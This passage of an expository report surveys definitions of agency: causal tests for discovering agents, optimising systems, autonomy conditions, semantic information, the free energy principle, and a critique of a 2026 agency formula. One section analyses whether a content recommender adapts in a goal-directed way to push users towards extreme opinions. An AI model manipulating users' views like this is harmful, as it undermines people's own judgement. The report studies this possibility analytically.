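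If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.7$. The table gives the same calculation for other conditions.

| Chance of slipping | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if it goes right | Success if it goes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

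When the chance that the cheese is on the right falls from 0.9 to 0.1, a mouse that knows this will start going left. It will also start going left if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. So the model has arrows from both the cheese and the ice to the mouse's decision rule.

The mouse has to be able to learn about the change, so Kenton and colleagues suggest imagining that an experimenter puts it back in the middle square many times and that it can base its rule on earlier trials. An intervention on a mechanism applies to every trial, so the mouse can discover it. An intervention on an ordinary variable, such as secretly moving the cheese once, applies to a single trial after the mouse has settled on a rule. The mouse can't adapt to that, so its failure to adapt doesn't count against its being an agent.

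### Which effects the system cares about

The mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese, but it presumably cares about the ice only because slipping affects whether it gets the cheese. An observer also needs to exclude things that respond passively, such as a weathercock, which turns with the wind but not in order to achieve anything.

Kenton and colleagues use two tests. Suppose that the rule for a variable $V$ responds to the rule for another variable $W$.

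- Cut off the effects of $W$, so that nothing further along depends on it. If $V$'s rule still responds, $W$ matters for its own sake.
- Cut off the effects of $V$. If $V$'s rule stops responding, it was responding for the sake of those effects.

They call an arrow that passes both tests *terminal*.

The arrow from the cheese to the mouse's rule is terminal because getting the cheese has no further effects in the model to cut off. We could cut off the effects of the mouse's choice by having a machine put the mouse on a random side whatever it chose. Moving the cheese would then give the mouse no reason to choose differently, so it would stop responding to the cheese's location.

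The arrow from the ice isn't terminal, because the mouse's position is only a means to the cheese. Suppose the experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. The ice then makes no difference to the mouse's chance of getting cheese, so the mouse stops adapting to the ice.

The weathercock is not an agent by this definition, because it would still turn with the wind if its direction affected nothing. A falling stone is not an agent for the same reason. It would rise if gravity reversed, but it would do so whatever its movement led to.

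### From terminal arrows to agents

The procedure finds the arrows by taking each pair of variables, holding all the others fixed, changing one of the pair and checking whether the other responds. It then tests which arrows between mechanisms are terminal and uses them to label the ordinary variables. A variable is a decision if its mechanism has a terminal arrow coming in, and a utility if its mechanism has one going out. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

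In the mouse example, the procedure labels the choice as a decision and getting the cheese as a utility, and gives the position neither label. In a chain of ordinary physical causes, no rule changes in response to another, so the procedure finds no agents.

The labels show what a system cares about but not what it wants to happen. A mouse that hated cheese would also change sides when the cheese moved, and would get the same labels. So the procedure doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of the reversed reward.

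The procedure can find more than one agent in a single program. Some learning programs have two parts, a *critic* that predicts the reward for each action and an *actor* that uses those predictions to choose an action. Suppose we change what the actions lead to but hold the critic's predictions fixed. The actor's behavior stays the same, because it chooses actions only by those predictions. If we instead hold the actor fixed, the critic's predictions change, because it is trained to match the actual reward. The procedure therefore finds two agents with different goals. In a less detailed model that leaves out the critic, it finds one agent whose goal is reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both models accurate.

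The same test can separate aims from side effects. Someone who boils a kettle also steams up the window, but they would still boil it if steam didn't fog glass. Kenton and colleagues apply the test to a content recommender that might push its users towards extreme opinions because extreme users are easier to predict. An earlier proposal was to reward the system for the clicks a model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change anyone's opinions.

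Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the user model comes from. Engineers often fit such models to records of people's past clicks. If recommendations began to affect people's opinions differently, the records would change, then the user model, and then the recommendations. On this reading, the system is still adapting to how its recommendations change people, which suggests that it influences them in a goal-directed way.

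### What the correctness theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure labels every decision and utility correctly, and assigns them to the right agents, if five assumptions hold:

- If we connect each decision to the utilities of its own agent that it affects, each connected group belongs to a single agent and contains at least one decision and one utility.
- Whatever interventions the experimenter makes, every agent maximises its expected utility in every situation it could face, given how the others will act.
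- An agent with several equally good rules always picks between them in the same order.
- Only the mechanisms of decisions have terminal arrows coming in.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

The assumption about connected groups excludes some ordinary situations. If a person and a robot assistant share a single utility, the procedure treats them as one agent. It can also miss an agent whose decision affects only somebody else's utility. Suppose customers at a pub pay before the barman pours. A generous pour pleases the customer but comes too late to affect that payment, so the pub gains from pouring well only because customers respond to its habits. In such a case, the procedure doesn't label the pour as a decision or the income as a utility.

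For a descriptive theory, the most important assumption is that agents maximise expected utility. The observer doesn't have to know the utility, because the procedure finds it. But the proof requires each agent to switch to the best rule whenever an intervention changes which rule is best. So the theorem shows that the procedure can find ideal agents in a world that contains them, but not that a cell or machine labelled "decision" is maximising anything.

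The arrows are reliable even without this assumption. Kenton and colleagues prove separately, without referring to utility, that the procedure finds the right arrows, including the terminal ones, in any model of this kind where the experimenter can cut off the effects of every variable. For example, a real mouse might go right eight times in ten before the cheese moves and four times in ten afterwards. This is far from optimal, but the mouse's rule has changed, and the arrow records the change.

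The labels are less reliable. Kenton and colleagues list weaker conditions under which the procedure will find a decision. The model must include the utility or a variable through which the decision affects it, and whichever it includes must matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour. Some available intervention must also change which policy is best, in a way that the agent can respond to. They acknowledge that the procedure may also produce false positives under these conditions.

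For example, suppose a stream keeps washing stones into a pipe. Small stones go straight through and large ones roll away from the opening, but a stone of the right size gets stuck. If someone widens the pipe, the stuck stone washes out and eventually a larger one takes its place, so the size of the stuck stone responds to the pipe's width. The size would still respond if a stuck stone had no effect on the water. But if stones stayed or left regardless of their size, the typical size would no longer depend on how easily stones stayed. This example passes both tests, so the procedure labels the stone's size as a decision and its staying in the pipe as a utility.

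Few people would say that the stream wants to block the pipe. The theorem avoids such cases by assuming that only decisions have incoming terminal arrows. But an observer can't check this assumption without already knowing which variables are decisions.

The procedure can also make the opposite mistake. A mouse used to following the cheese may keep doing so after a machine starts putting the cheese on a random side. Its rule still responds to the cheese even though its choices have no effect, so the arrow isn't terminal and the procedure doesn't label the choice as a decision. An ideal agent wouldn't do this, because it would have no reason to switch between equally useless rules. Animals and people often act from habit, so the procedure may miss some of their decisions.

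*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an agent as a map that gives a policy for every change to the environment, and calls the agent "robustly capable" if each of those policies is optimal. Under this definition, a system that adapts badly can still be an agent. But a map can also give the same policy every time, as the rock does, so the definition alone doesn't distinguish agents from other systems. It wasn't meant to, and the paper notes that its results also apply to AI systems that are not agents.

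### The thermostat and its designer

People easily pass Kenton and colleagues' test because they usually change what they do when they learn that their actions have different consequences, and an experimenter can tell them about the change.

A thermostat would not adapt if its actions had other effects. Suppose someone modifies a heater so that it cools the room when switched on. The thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, and the room will get colder. But if the designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is.

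They say much the same about a trained network. If the rules of Go changed so that the smaller territory won, AlphaGo's policy network would keep making the moves that used to win, because its weights are fixed. Training under the new rules would produce a network that played differently. So by this test a policy with fixed weights is generally not an agent, but the system that includes the training process is.

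The bacterium probably belongs with the thermostat. An individual cell with a fixed rule would keep swimming straight when food was increasing, even if doing so began to take it away from food, though evolution might eventually change the rule. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, made a similar point about reflexes in the comments on Kenton and colleagues' post about it. He argued that evolution in other surroundings would have given people other spinal reflexes, and so he traced a reflex back to "an agentic decision by evolution".

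Kenton and colleagues think it is an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. They accept that having to consider how something was made may seem inconvenient.

This explains well why a thermostat suits its job. It accounts for some of the disagreement over whether a thermostat is an agent, since people who call it one may be thinking of the purpose it was built for. It also gives a reason to treat a doorstop differently from a rock that happened to roll into place, because whoever put the doorstop there would have chosen a different one if the door had been heavier.

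Including the designer in the system, though, doesn't tell us whether the thermostat itself is an agent. The designer is already an agent, so any system that includes the designer contains one. A chair together with its carpenter also passes the test, because the carpenter would have made the chair taller for taller customers. Passing the test in this way therefore doesn't explain why a thermostat seems more like an agent than a chair does. Also, if a reflex can inherit agency from evolution, it is hard to see why the rock can't inherit it from the stream that selected it.

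The argument is more informative about training. If the rules of Go change, the training program adapts the network automatically, so no person has to notice the change and redesign the network. An engineer who knows that the whole system adapts can predict that the next network will pursue whatever the training rewards under the new rules.

A system's goal may differ from the goal of whatever created it. Evolution favours organisms that leave descendants, yet some people try not to have any. Someone who switches to a different contraceptive when the first one stops working is adapting towards a goal of their own. An observer who looked only at the process that produced them would misidentify that goal.

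Everitt said he was interested in what might be called "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves instead of inheriting their agency from evolution, design or training. He thought a human would qualify, since people can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but an ant probably wouldn't quite. He described these ideas as half-developed.

### Fixed networks that adapt to their input

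Some networks adapt without changing their weights. For example, if a user tells a language model in the prompt that the ice has become more slippery, the model may then choose the other side.

In a later post, *agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues address this case using Dennett's classification of agents by how they adapt. Darwinian agents adapt by evolution, Skinnerian agents by experience, Popperian agents by planning, and Gregorian agents by learning from others. They say language models are "likely" Gregorian, the highest of the four levels, because people can teach them things in the prompt and they learn so much from human writing during training.

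Whether such a model meets the original definition depends on what we mean by its policy. If a policy specifies what the system does after every possible history, as it has so far in this report, then nothing changes the system's policy. For example, a person's policy already specifies what they would do after learning that the cheese had moved. For adaptation to mean anything, we have to divide the history into episodes and ask how earlier episodes affect the rule that the system follows in the current one.

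Suppose a language model plays the mouse's game with the results of the last hundred trials in its prompt. Its weights determine a single function from prompts to moves. If we treat the whole prompt as an observation, that function is the model's rule, and it never changes, so the model fails the test. If we instead treat the results of earlier trials as the model's experience, its rule is what it would do next given those results. That rule changes when the ice changes, so the model passes.

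The second description seems fairer, because it is how Kenton and colleagues treat the mouse, which also adapts to earlier trials. Their conclusion about trained policies then holds for networks that have no record of what happened before. AlphaGo's policy network can't learn from its input that the rules have changed, because it receives only a board position.

On this reading, a slightly better thermostat also counts as an agent. An engineer could add a few lines of code that check every hour whether switching the heater on has made the room warmer, and reverse the rule if it hasn't. This thermostat would adapt on its own to a heater that cools the room. It seems odd that those few lines should turn a device into an agent.

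It seems less odd if agency comes in degrees. MacDermott and colleagues suggest several ways to measure adaptation:

- Speed. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow warmer fur.
- Effectiveness. How well does the system perform after a change, compared with how it performed before?
- Robustness. Which changes to its environment can it cope with?
- Retargetability. Which changes to its goal can it cope with?

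The improved thermostat would do well on speed but badly on robustness, since it can handle only one kind of change. The ordinary thermostat and its designers can together handle many kinds, but may take years to adapt. The post adds other dimensions, such as how many options a system has and how consistently it pursues a long-term goal. It ranks humans above fish and fish above thermostats, but says AlphaGo pursues its goal more consistently than a human and has far fewer options. It leaves open whether a single formal theory could combine these dimensions.

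### Running the experiments

To apply the test to a real system, an experimenter must be able to change what the system's actions lead to. This is easy in a computer game, where a programmer can change the effect of every button. It is much harder for a bacterium, since the experimenter would have to change what happens when it swims towards food. The correctness theorem requires even more control, since the experimenter must be able to impose any deterministic rule on any variable.

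The number of experiments also grows quickly. In a comment on the post, Zachary Kenton estimated that the running time would grow with the square of the number of variables, and said more efficient methods might exist. The number of pairs to test does grow with the square, but the basic procedure can rule out an arrow only by checking every setting of the other variables too. With 20 two-valued variables, there are 380 ordered pairs and $2^{18}$ settings for each pair, which makes about 100 million comparisons.

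Kenton suggested merging variables when this takes too many resources. He had no results on the effects of merging, and expected that it wouldn't usually affect whether the procedure finds any agents but could affect how many it finds and which variables it labels as decisions.

A more basic problem is making sure that the system can find out about each change. If the cheese has moved and a mouse still goes to the right, the mouse may not be an agent, or it may not have noticed the change or had enough trials to learn. Strictly, measuring a mechanism takes infinitely many trials, because the experimenter has to wait until the system has finished learning. In practice, the experimenter must decide when to stop. An hour may be enough for a mouse, but a factory that makes thermostats could need several years, and a species far longer.

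The observer also has to decide which variables are mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues object that Kenton and colleagues never define what counts as one. They draw the mouse from their own main example with and without mechanism variables. They regard the two drawings as essentially the same causal model, but Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent only in the one with mechanism variables. MacDermott and colleagues' own measure, MEG, needs no mechanism variables and gives a degree instead of a yes or no.

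Ryan Carey, who has also worked on causal models of agents, raised a similar objection in the comments on Kenton and colleagues' post. To apply the definition to a physical system, an observer must know what counts as a policy and as a representation of its influence on the world. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He doubted that these questions have objectively right answers. He thought the definition gives some conceptual clarity but mainly shows how hard it is to identify agents.

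Everitt agreed that the method relies on dividing up the variables, and replied that a repeated game gives a natural way to do it. Suppose a gambler repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. The observer starts with only the choices and the payouts. The gambler's choice in round 2 depends on the choice and payout in round 1, which depend on the machines' odds. If we drop the round 1 results from the model but keep their influence, we get an arrow from the odds to the gambler's rule. We can then merge the rounds into a single model with a mechanism for each variable.

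This answer works well for gamblers and laboratory mice, whose experience comes in similar rounds. It is less helpful for an ant in a battle it will fight only once, or for any system whose life has no obvious divisions. The observer must also decide which choices and rewards to record, and the labels depend on that decision.

Everitt considered the practical difficulties almost irrelevant, because he saw the work's main value as clarifying how concepts such as influence, incentives and agency are related. The definition helps with that by identifying an experiment that would distinguish the rock from the mouse, even if nobody can carry out the corresponding experiment on a cell.

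*Discovering Agents* advises on choosing variables, such as including only those that one can clearly measure and change, but it has no method for finding them, which someone looking for unfamiliar agents would need. The LessWrong post *unsupervised agent discovery* calls for a method for finding agents in raw data without starting from units that people already recognise as agents. It argues that overlooking an agent is more dangerous than seeing one too many. By that standard, missing a decision because the agent acts from habit would be a more serious error than wrongly counting the stream as an agent, which would be tolerable.

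## Goals read from the dynamics of a system

Kenton and colleagues' test changes what a system's actions lead to. A simpler experiment is to push the system off course and see whether it still ends up in the same place. If someone's usual path is blocked and they reach the shops by another one, we can tell they were going to the shops without first listing their possible goals. Several accounts of agency likewise start from what a system physically does, and look for its goal either in the state it tends towards or in the conditions it needs to survive.

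### Systems that return to a target

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set of starting states, even if something disturbs it on the way. The larger set is its *basin of attraction*.

One of Flint's examples is a program that calculates the square root of 2. It starts with a guess of 1 and repeatedly adjusts it by a small step that reduces the error. If someone overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running, the next steps bring it back towards 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. The program recovers only from values within the basin, though, and overwriting the guess with −1 sends it to the other root, −1.414.

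For Flint, optimisation is a matter of degree. A ball in a bowl is also an optimising system, because it ends up at the bottom wherever we release it and however we nudge it. It is a weak one, since a barrier across the slope would stop it. If we add a robot programmed to get the ball to the bottom, the robot can lift the ball over the barrier, so the larger system copes with more kinds of disturbance.

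A thermostat qualifies if we include the heater and the room, because the room returns to about 20 degrees from a wide range of colder temperatures.

A tree does better than either. Flint imagines one growing in a sealed region 100 metres across. Almost all arrangements of the region's atoms are a uniform gas, and only a tiny fraction contain a full-grown tree. Yet any state with a living seed or tree in it develops into one with a full-grown tree. Cutting off a branch changes the tree's final shape but doesn't stop it growing, and a tree cut at the base can grow a new trunk.

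A satellite doesn't qualify, because if it is knocked into a new orbit, it stays there. A bottle cap doesn't qualify either, because it keeps water in a bottle but doesn't bring back a drop that gets out. The rock in the pipe fails for the same reason. A falling stone does qualify, but only in the same weak way as the ball.

Flint also describes optimising systems by two other properties. *Duality* is how far we can separate the part that optimises from the part it acts on. When a robot moves a vase, the robot is clearly the optimising part, but a tree has no such division. *Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change could give the system a different target and leave it just as robust. Changing a few bits of the robot's memory could make it put the vase somewhere else, but no tiny change will make the ball roll to a new place. The tree is in between, because retargeting it would require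 altering the genes in all its cells at once.

A digital thermostat resembles the robot on both properties. The thermostat and heater act on the air in the room, and changing one stored number from 20 to 18 changes the target. This may be part of why a thermostat seems more like an agent than a ball in a bowl does. But the thermostat also ranks above the tree on both properties, although the tree recovers from far more disturbance.

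### Which part is the agent?

Flint's definition applies to a whole system, so it doesn't say which part is the agent. Daniel Filan had raised a similar difficulty about an earlier definition of optimisation, asking whether a liver optimises for money, since a person can't earn money without one. Flint replies that the question need not have an answer, just as we can't say whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. This is reasonable for optimisation, but a theory of agents has to say what the agents are. Duality measures how clear the division is but doesn't provide a way to find it.

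A reviewer of *The ground of optimization* objected that the paper's definition leaves out learning. An agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. The reviewer argued that a definition that doesn't require this ability puts runaway global warming in the same category as a dangerous AI system, because the warming "optimises" for higher temperatures.

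Flint may also seem to have only replaced the utility function with a target. *Defining optimization* notes that one could call any outcome the target of the system that produced it, just as one can find a utility function for any series of choices. Flint's definition rules out the crudest version of this, because the target has to stay the same for many starting points.

However, the observer still chooses how to describe the states. Flint says that billiard balls bouncing around a table are not an optimising system, because if we move one, they come to rest in different positions. But if a state includes the balls' speeds as well as their positions, "all the balls at rest" is a small target that the table reaches from almost any start, whatever we do to the balls on the way. If a state also includes the motion of every atom, the target is no longer small, because there are far more ways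 for the energy to be spread through a slightly warmer table than for it to be in the moving balls. The same argument applies to the ball in the bowl, and Flint himself uses it to deny that the universe is optimising for disorder.

This definition allows an agent to sacrifice itself. A honeybee that stings a bear usually dies, but the target is a hive with no bear in it, and the bee's survival isn't part of that target. The dead bee can't respond if the bear comes back, though, so the system that reliably returns to the target is the hive, with its thousands of other bees.

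### Norms that come from staying alive

Flint's definition puts the ball and the bacterium in the same class. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) separates them by requiring three things of an agent.

The first is *individuality*, which means that the system must mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a pen make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If an agent also needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another observer, and so on. A cell avoids this regress because it makes its own boundary, as Maturana and Varela had argued. More exactly, each process in the system must depend on at least one other and support at least one other, and must run down if separated from the rest.

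The second condition is *interactional asymmetry*, which means that the system must be the active source of what it does. Barandiaran and colleagues considered and rejected two simpler versions. An agent need not supply most of the energy for its actions, because a gliding bird uses the wind's. Nor can we rely on statistical measures of which side influences the other, because someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in almost the same way. What distinguishes the diver is that the diver's own muscles brought about the change from standing to falling. If $S$ is the state of the system and $E$ the state of its environment, they write

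$$\frac{dS}{dt}=F_Q(S,E),\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=G_Q(S,E),\qquad \Delta p=H_T(S)$$

The system and its environment have the same role in the first two equations, since each affects the other under some set of conditions $Q$. In the third equation, the system changes one of those conditions, $p$, during a limited period $T$. For the diver, $p$ might be contact with the ground.

The third condition is *normativity*, which means that the system can fail at something by its own standards. A cell that fails to repair its membrane dies, whereas a planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity. Barandiaran and colleagues think this gives the cell a norm that no observer has to supply.

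They apply the conditions to particular interactions, so the same animal can be an agent in one and not in another:

| Interaction | Individual? | Active source? | Own norm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas held in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes |
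| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The bacterium is an agent because it controls its own movement and stays alive by finding food. This is a reason to treat it differently from a thermostat.

A thermostat arguably meets the second condition, since it changes how much heat flows into the room. But its parts don't make or sustain one another, and it would stay intact in a cold room. Its standard of success is the temperature someone sets on the dial, and Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system which satisfies only norms imposed from outside is not a model of agency.

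A guided missile fails this definition in the same way. It steers itself and carries its own fuel, so it is an active source of its movement. But somebody else chose its target, and it destroys itself when it hits that target. An engineer could predict its path very well by treating it as wanting to hit the target, so it counts as an agent under Dennett's definition but not under this one.

Some machines are harder to exclude. A robot vacuum cleaner drives itself to its dock when its battery is low, and its driving and charging would each soon stop without the other. This seems to satisfy the definition as written, which requires the processes to support one another but doesn't require the system to make its own parts. The bacterium's rule came from evolution, so it isn't clear that the robot should be excluded because a programmer imposed its rule about docking.

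Barandiaran and colleagues accept that agents need not be alive. They also admit that the second requirement is incomplete, because the modeler often decides whether something counts as a condition or an ordinary variable.

### Survival as the only goal

For simple organisms, this account replaces the utility function with survival. This helps distinguish organisms from stones. We can always find a utility function for a stone, but a stone has no norms because it has no self-sustaining network of processes. But the account also gives all bacteria, and apparently all people, the same basic goal.

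The honeybee's sting is then hard to explain. Under the definition, an agent's adjustments must help maintain some of the processes that make it up, but stinging kills the bee and ends those processes. We could say that the hive is the agent. Treating the group as the agent seems natural for bees, but less so when a soldier jumps on a grenade to save two strangers.

Barandiaran and colleagues could give another answer, because they say that a norm need not come from biological survival. In their view, habits and patterns of brain activity can also sustain themselves, so a hunger striker might be maintaining a commitment at the expense of her body. To avoid counting every habit as an agent, we would have to show that the commitment is a network of processes that keep one another going. Barandiaran and colleagues leave most of that work for the future.

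In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) still grounds agency in self-maintenance and traces it from the first cells to human autonomy. He argues that goals take the place of equilibria in agents. Flint, by contrast, treats the ball's equilibrium at the bottom of the bowl as its target.

### Information that keeps a system going

*Defining Agency* offers no way to calculate how much of an agent something is. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) starts from a similar idea about self-maintenance, but measures how much of the information a system has about its surroundings helps the system keep existing.

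*Viability* is their measure of the extent to which a system still exists after a chosen time. They define it as minus the entropy of the system's state, in bits. Living things have low entropy because very few arrangements of their atoms are alive. One estimate for *E. coli* is that only about one arrangement in $2^{46{,}000{,}000}$ is alive.

To find out whether a system's information matters, they *scramble* it. This means breaking the correlation between the system and its surroundings and leaving everything else alone. They give three examples:

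- Rocks. If we swap rocks between fields, they are no more likely to have crumbled after a year.
- Hurricanes. If we move hurricanes to other places with warm sea and cool air, they are about as intact an hour later.
- Birds that hide food. If we move the birds to random places, they can't find their stores, and more of them die within the year.

The *value* of the information is how much viability falls when the information is scrambled. Suppose food lies to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability, and the mouse knows which. A mouse that misses the food dies. Suppose also that a live mouse has one possible state and a dead one has 1,024 equally likely states, which is 10 bits of entropy. The informed mouse always lives, so its entropy is 0. If its information is scrambled, it lives half the time, and its entropy is $1+\tfrac{1}{2}\times10=6$ bits. The first term is the uncertainty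 about whether the mouse is alive, and the second is the average uncertainty about its body's state once that is known. The mouse's one bit of information is therefore worth 6 bits of viability.

A system may also have information that doesn't affect its viability. To exclude it, Kolchinsky and Wolpert partially scramble the information by making some situations indistinguishable to the system. They define *semantic information* as the smallest amount of information the system can keep without its viability changing.

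In their main example, food is equally likely to be in any of five places in a row. The agent starts in the middle, knows where the food is, and can eat it from one place away. It has $\log_2 5=2.32$ bits of information about the food. But if the food is in one of the three middle places, the agent can eat at once, so it doesn't need to know which. It needs to know only whether the food is at the left end, in the middle three or at the right end. These have probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so the semantic information is

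$$0.2\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.2}+0.6\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.6}+0.2\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.2}=1.37\text{ bits}$$

About 59% of the agent's information is therefore meaningful. If we scramble all of it, the agent heads for a random place and sometimes starves, and its viability falls by about 22.1 bits.

A bacterium must gather information as it swims, so scrambling the information it has at the start isn't enough. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's second version, for such cases, scrambles the flow of information from the surroundings into the system at each step. *Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) applied the theory to a simulated forager, using expected lifetime as the measure of viability. Adding noise to the forager's sensor sharply reduced its lifetime once the noise passed a critical level. Below a threshold amount of information, every bit affected how long the forager survived.

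Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a lot of semantic information. By this measure, the bacterium is an agent and the rock isn't. The thermostat isn't one either, because scrambling its temperature readings would make the room too hot or too cold but wouldn't damage the thermostat. AlphaGo's policy network also has almost no semantic information, since its weights stay on a disk whether it wins or loses. But if engineers delete the networks that lose, the network's information about the board affects whether it survives, even though it plays exactly as before.

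### Viability compared with utility

Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses the viability function, as economists choose a utility function. They reply that viability applies to every physical system, that almost any goal requires the agent to survive, and that it may be possible to derive viability from the dynamics. The first point is a real advantage because it stops an observer from inventing a special goal for each system. But survival is a condition for achieving most goals, whatever they are, so we can't use viability to determine whether a person wants to be a painter or a dentist.

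Low entropy is also an imperfect measure of survival. An insect trapped in resin may keep its form for millions of years, whereas a free one soon dies and decays. Over a long enough timescale, information that led the insect into the resin could have positive value. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention an alternative, the probability that the system is in a state where it can still maintain itself, but for most organisms nobody can list those states.

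The honeybee's information about the bear has negative value for the bee, because the bee would live longer if it couldn't find the bear. Kolchinsky and Wolpert interpret negative value as a kind of mistake, as in their example of a mutant bacterium that detects food and swims away from it. By this standard the bee has misread its surroundings, which seems wrong, since it found the bear and stung it.

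Whether the bee still counts as an agent depends on which measure we use. The value of its information is negative, but the amount of its semantic information can't be negative, because it counts every bit that affects viability, whether it helps or harms. Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave open which measure is best for identifying agents. The amount seems better, because it doesn't require an agent to act in its own interest. A guided missile could then count as an agent, since its information about the target determines when it blows up.

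### The free energy principle

Viability does not account for what a system believes, whereas Karl Friston's *free energy principle* offers an account of both beliefs and goals. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021) describes the principle as the claim that any dynamical system can be interpreted as performing Bayesian inference about its surroundings.

The account starts with a Markov blanket between the system and the outside world. It then treats the system's internal state as representing probabilities $q(x)$ for the external state $x$. If the system senses $s$, its free energy is

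$$F=-\ln p(s)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(x)\,\|\,p(x\mid s)\bigr)$$

The first term is called *surprise*, and is large when $s$ is improbable. The second measures how far the system's beliefs are from the correct ones given $s$, and is zero when they match. A system can reduce the second term by changing its beliefs, and the first by acting so that it senses something more probable. This way of describing action is called *active inference*.

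Suppose a fish senses water 99% of the time and air 1% of the time. Its surprise is 0.01 in water and 4.6 in air. When it lands on a river bank and flips back into the water, it reduces its surprise, so we can describe it as both expecting and wanting water.

This replaces utility with probability. If $p(s)$ is how often the system senses $s$, then its goal is whatever usually happens to it. A ball in a gently shaken bowl is usually near the bottom, so we could say that it expects to be there and acts to stay there, a belief and a desire like those of Dennett's lectern.

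A modeller can avoid this by choosing $p$ separately, so that it represents what the system prefers rather than what usually happens. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) distinguishes work that assumes an agent that minimises free energy from work that tries to show when such agents emerge from a physical process. Its technical objections apply only to the second kind, which is also the only kind that would be a descriptive theory in the sense relevant here. The first kind may be useful for modelling animals, but the modeller supplies the goal.

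Critics say the principle covers too much, since a description that fits everything can't pick out agents. Defenders can reply that it applies only to systems with a Markov blanket. *One person's modus ponens* (2022), a response to a critique by Raja and colleagues, mentions a "blanket index" that is zero for a strict blanket and measures how far other systems are from having one. But having a blanket is a weak requirement, as the example of people whispering down a line showed.

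Other critics have found that the principle applies to too few systems if we take all its assumptions strictly. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* examined the simplest suitable systems, which are linear, random and weakly connected to their surroundings. Even in these, two of the requirements held only for a very narrow range of parameters. The systems that met them had no asymmetry between perception and action, which is highly unusual for living things. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) adds that X-rays and gravity act on neurons without passing through the senses, so a brain has no strict blanket.

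*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) accepts that the original version of the free energy principle applies only to a particular class of objects, because it assumes that a system has settled into a steady state. It argues that a newer version, based on a system's whole path through time, avoids several of these objections. This would help answer the charge that the principle covers too little, but if it covers more systems, explaining what distinguishes the agents among them becomes more important.

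The honeybee is a problem for the version that reads preferences from what usually happens. A living bee has rarely lost its sting, so stinging should be very surprising. A modeller can fix this by giving the bee an even stronger expectation that the hive will be free of bears. This makes stinging rational, but a utility function could do the same.

### Curiosity and empowerment

In March 2026, Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, used active inference to propose a formula for agency itself. An agent is a self-sustaining system that minimises

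$$A=\alpha L_{\text{curiosity}}+\beta L_{\text{empowerment}}+\gamma L_{\text{other}}$$

The curiosity term measures how badly the system predicts its surroundings. *Empowerment* is the most information that a system's actions could carry about its future state. Someone with four buttons that reliably lead to four different rooms has 2 bits of empowerment, but would have none if all the buttons led to the same room. The last term covers any other goals.

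Kapelko's evidence for the formula is a table of six goals, such as gaining resources and staying alive, that would help with almost any other goal. He assigns each to curiosity, empowerment or both. He reports no experiments, and the categories are broad enough that it would be hard to find a goal that didn't fit.

The formula also has a problem with signs. Agents are supposed to seek empowerment, which the formula defines as growing with their control, but they are also supposed to minimise the total that includes it. If $\beta$ is positive, an agent would try to lose control. Curiosity has a similar problem, because the paper describes it both as minimising prediction errors and as seeking them out. Negative weights could fix the signs, but the paper doesn't specify any.

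If we correct the signs, Kapelko's formula replaces the utility function with two general-purpose goals, curiosity and empowerment, and its third term lets the observer put a utility function back. The formula needs the third term to treat a honeybee's fatal sting as the act of an agent, because a dead bee has no curiosity or empowerment. The same applies to a soldier who throws himself on a grenade. Without the third term, the formula would count his most deliberate act as evidence against his being an agent.

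To measure how agentic a system is, Kapelko proposes finding the reward function that its behaviour maximises and calculating how far that function is from the ideal one. The calculation first removes differences between rewards that don't affect behaviour. But a descriptive theory doesn't start with the system's reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann's gardener acts the same way under her ordinary reward and its reverse, and these would generally be at different distances from the ideal.

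Kapelko also concludes that agency is likely to emerge on its own when developers train large models, because the formula is smooth and convex (bowl-shaped) and therefore easy to optimise. The paper does not argue for convexity, and its argument for smoothness has a gap. Empowerment is the maximum over many possible ways of acting, and the maximum of smooth functions need not be smooth. For example, $x$ and $-x$ are both smooth, but the larger of the two has a corner at 0. Kapelko says that the definition rests on "rather weak formal grounds", so by itself it gives little reason to expect agents to appear in training.

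## What must be inside a system that behaves like an agent

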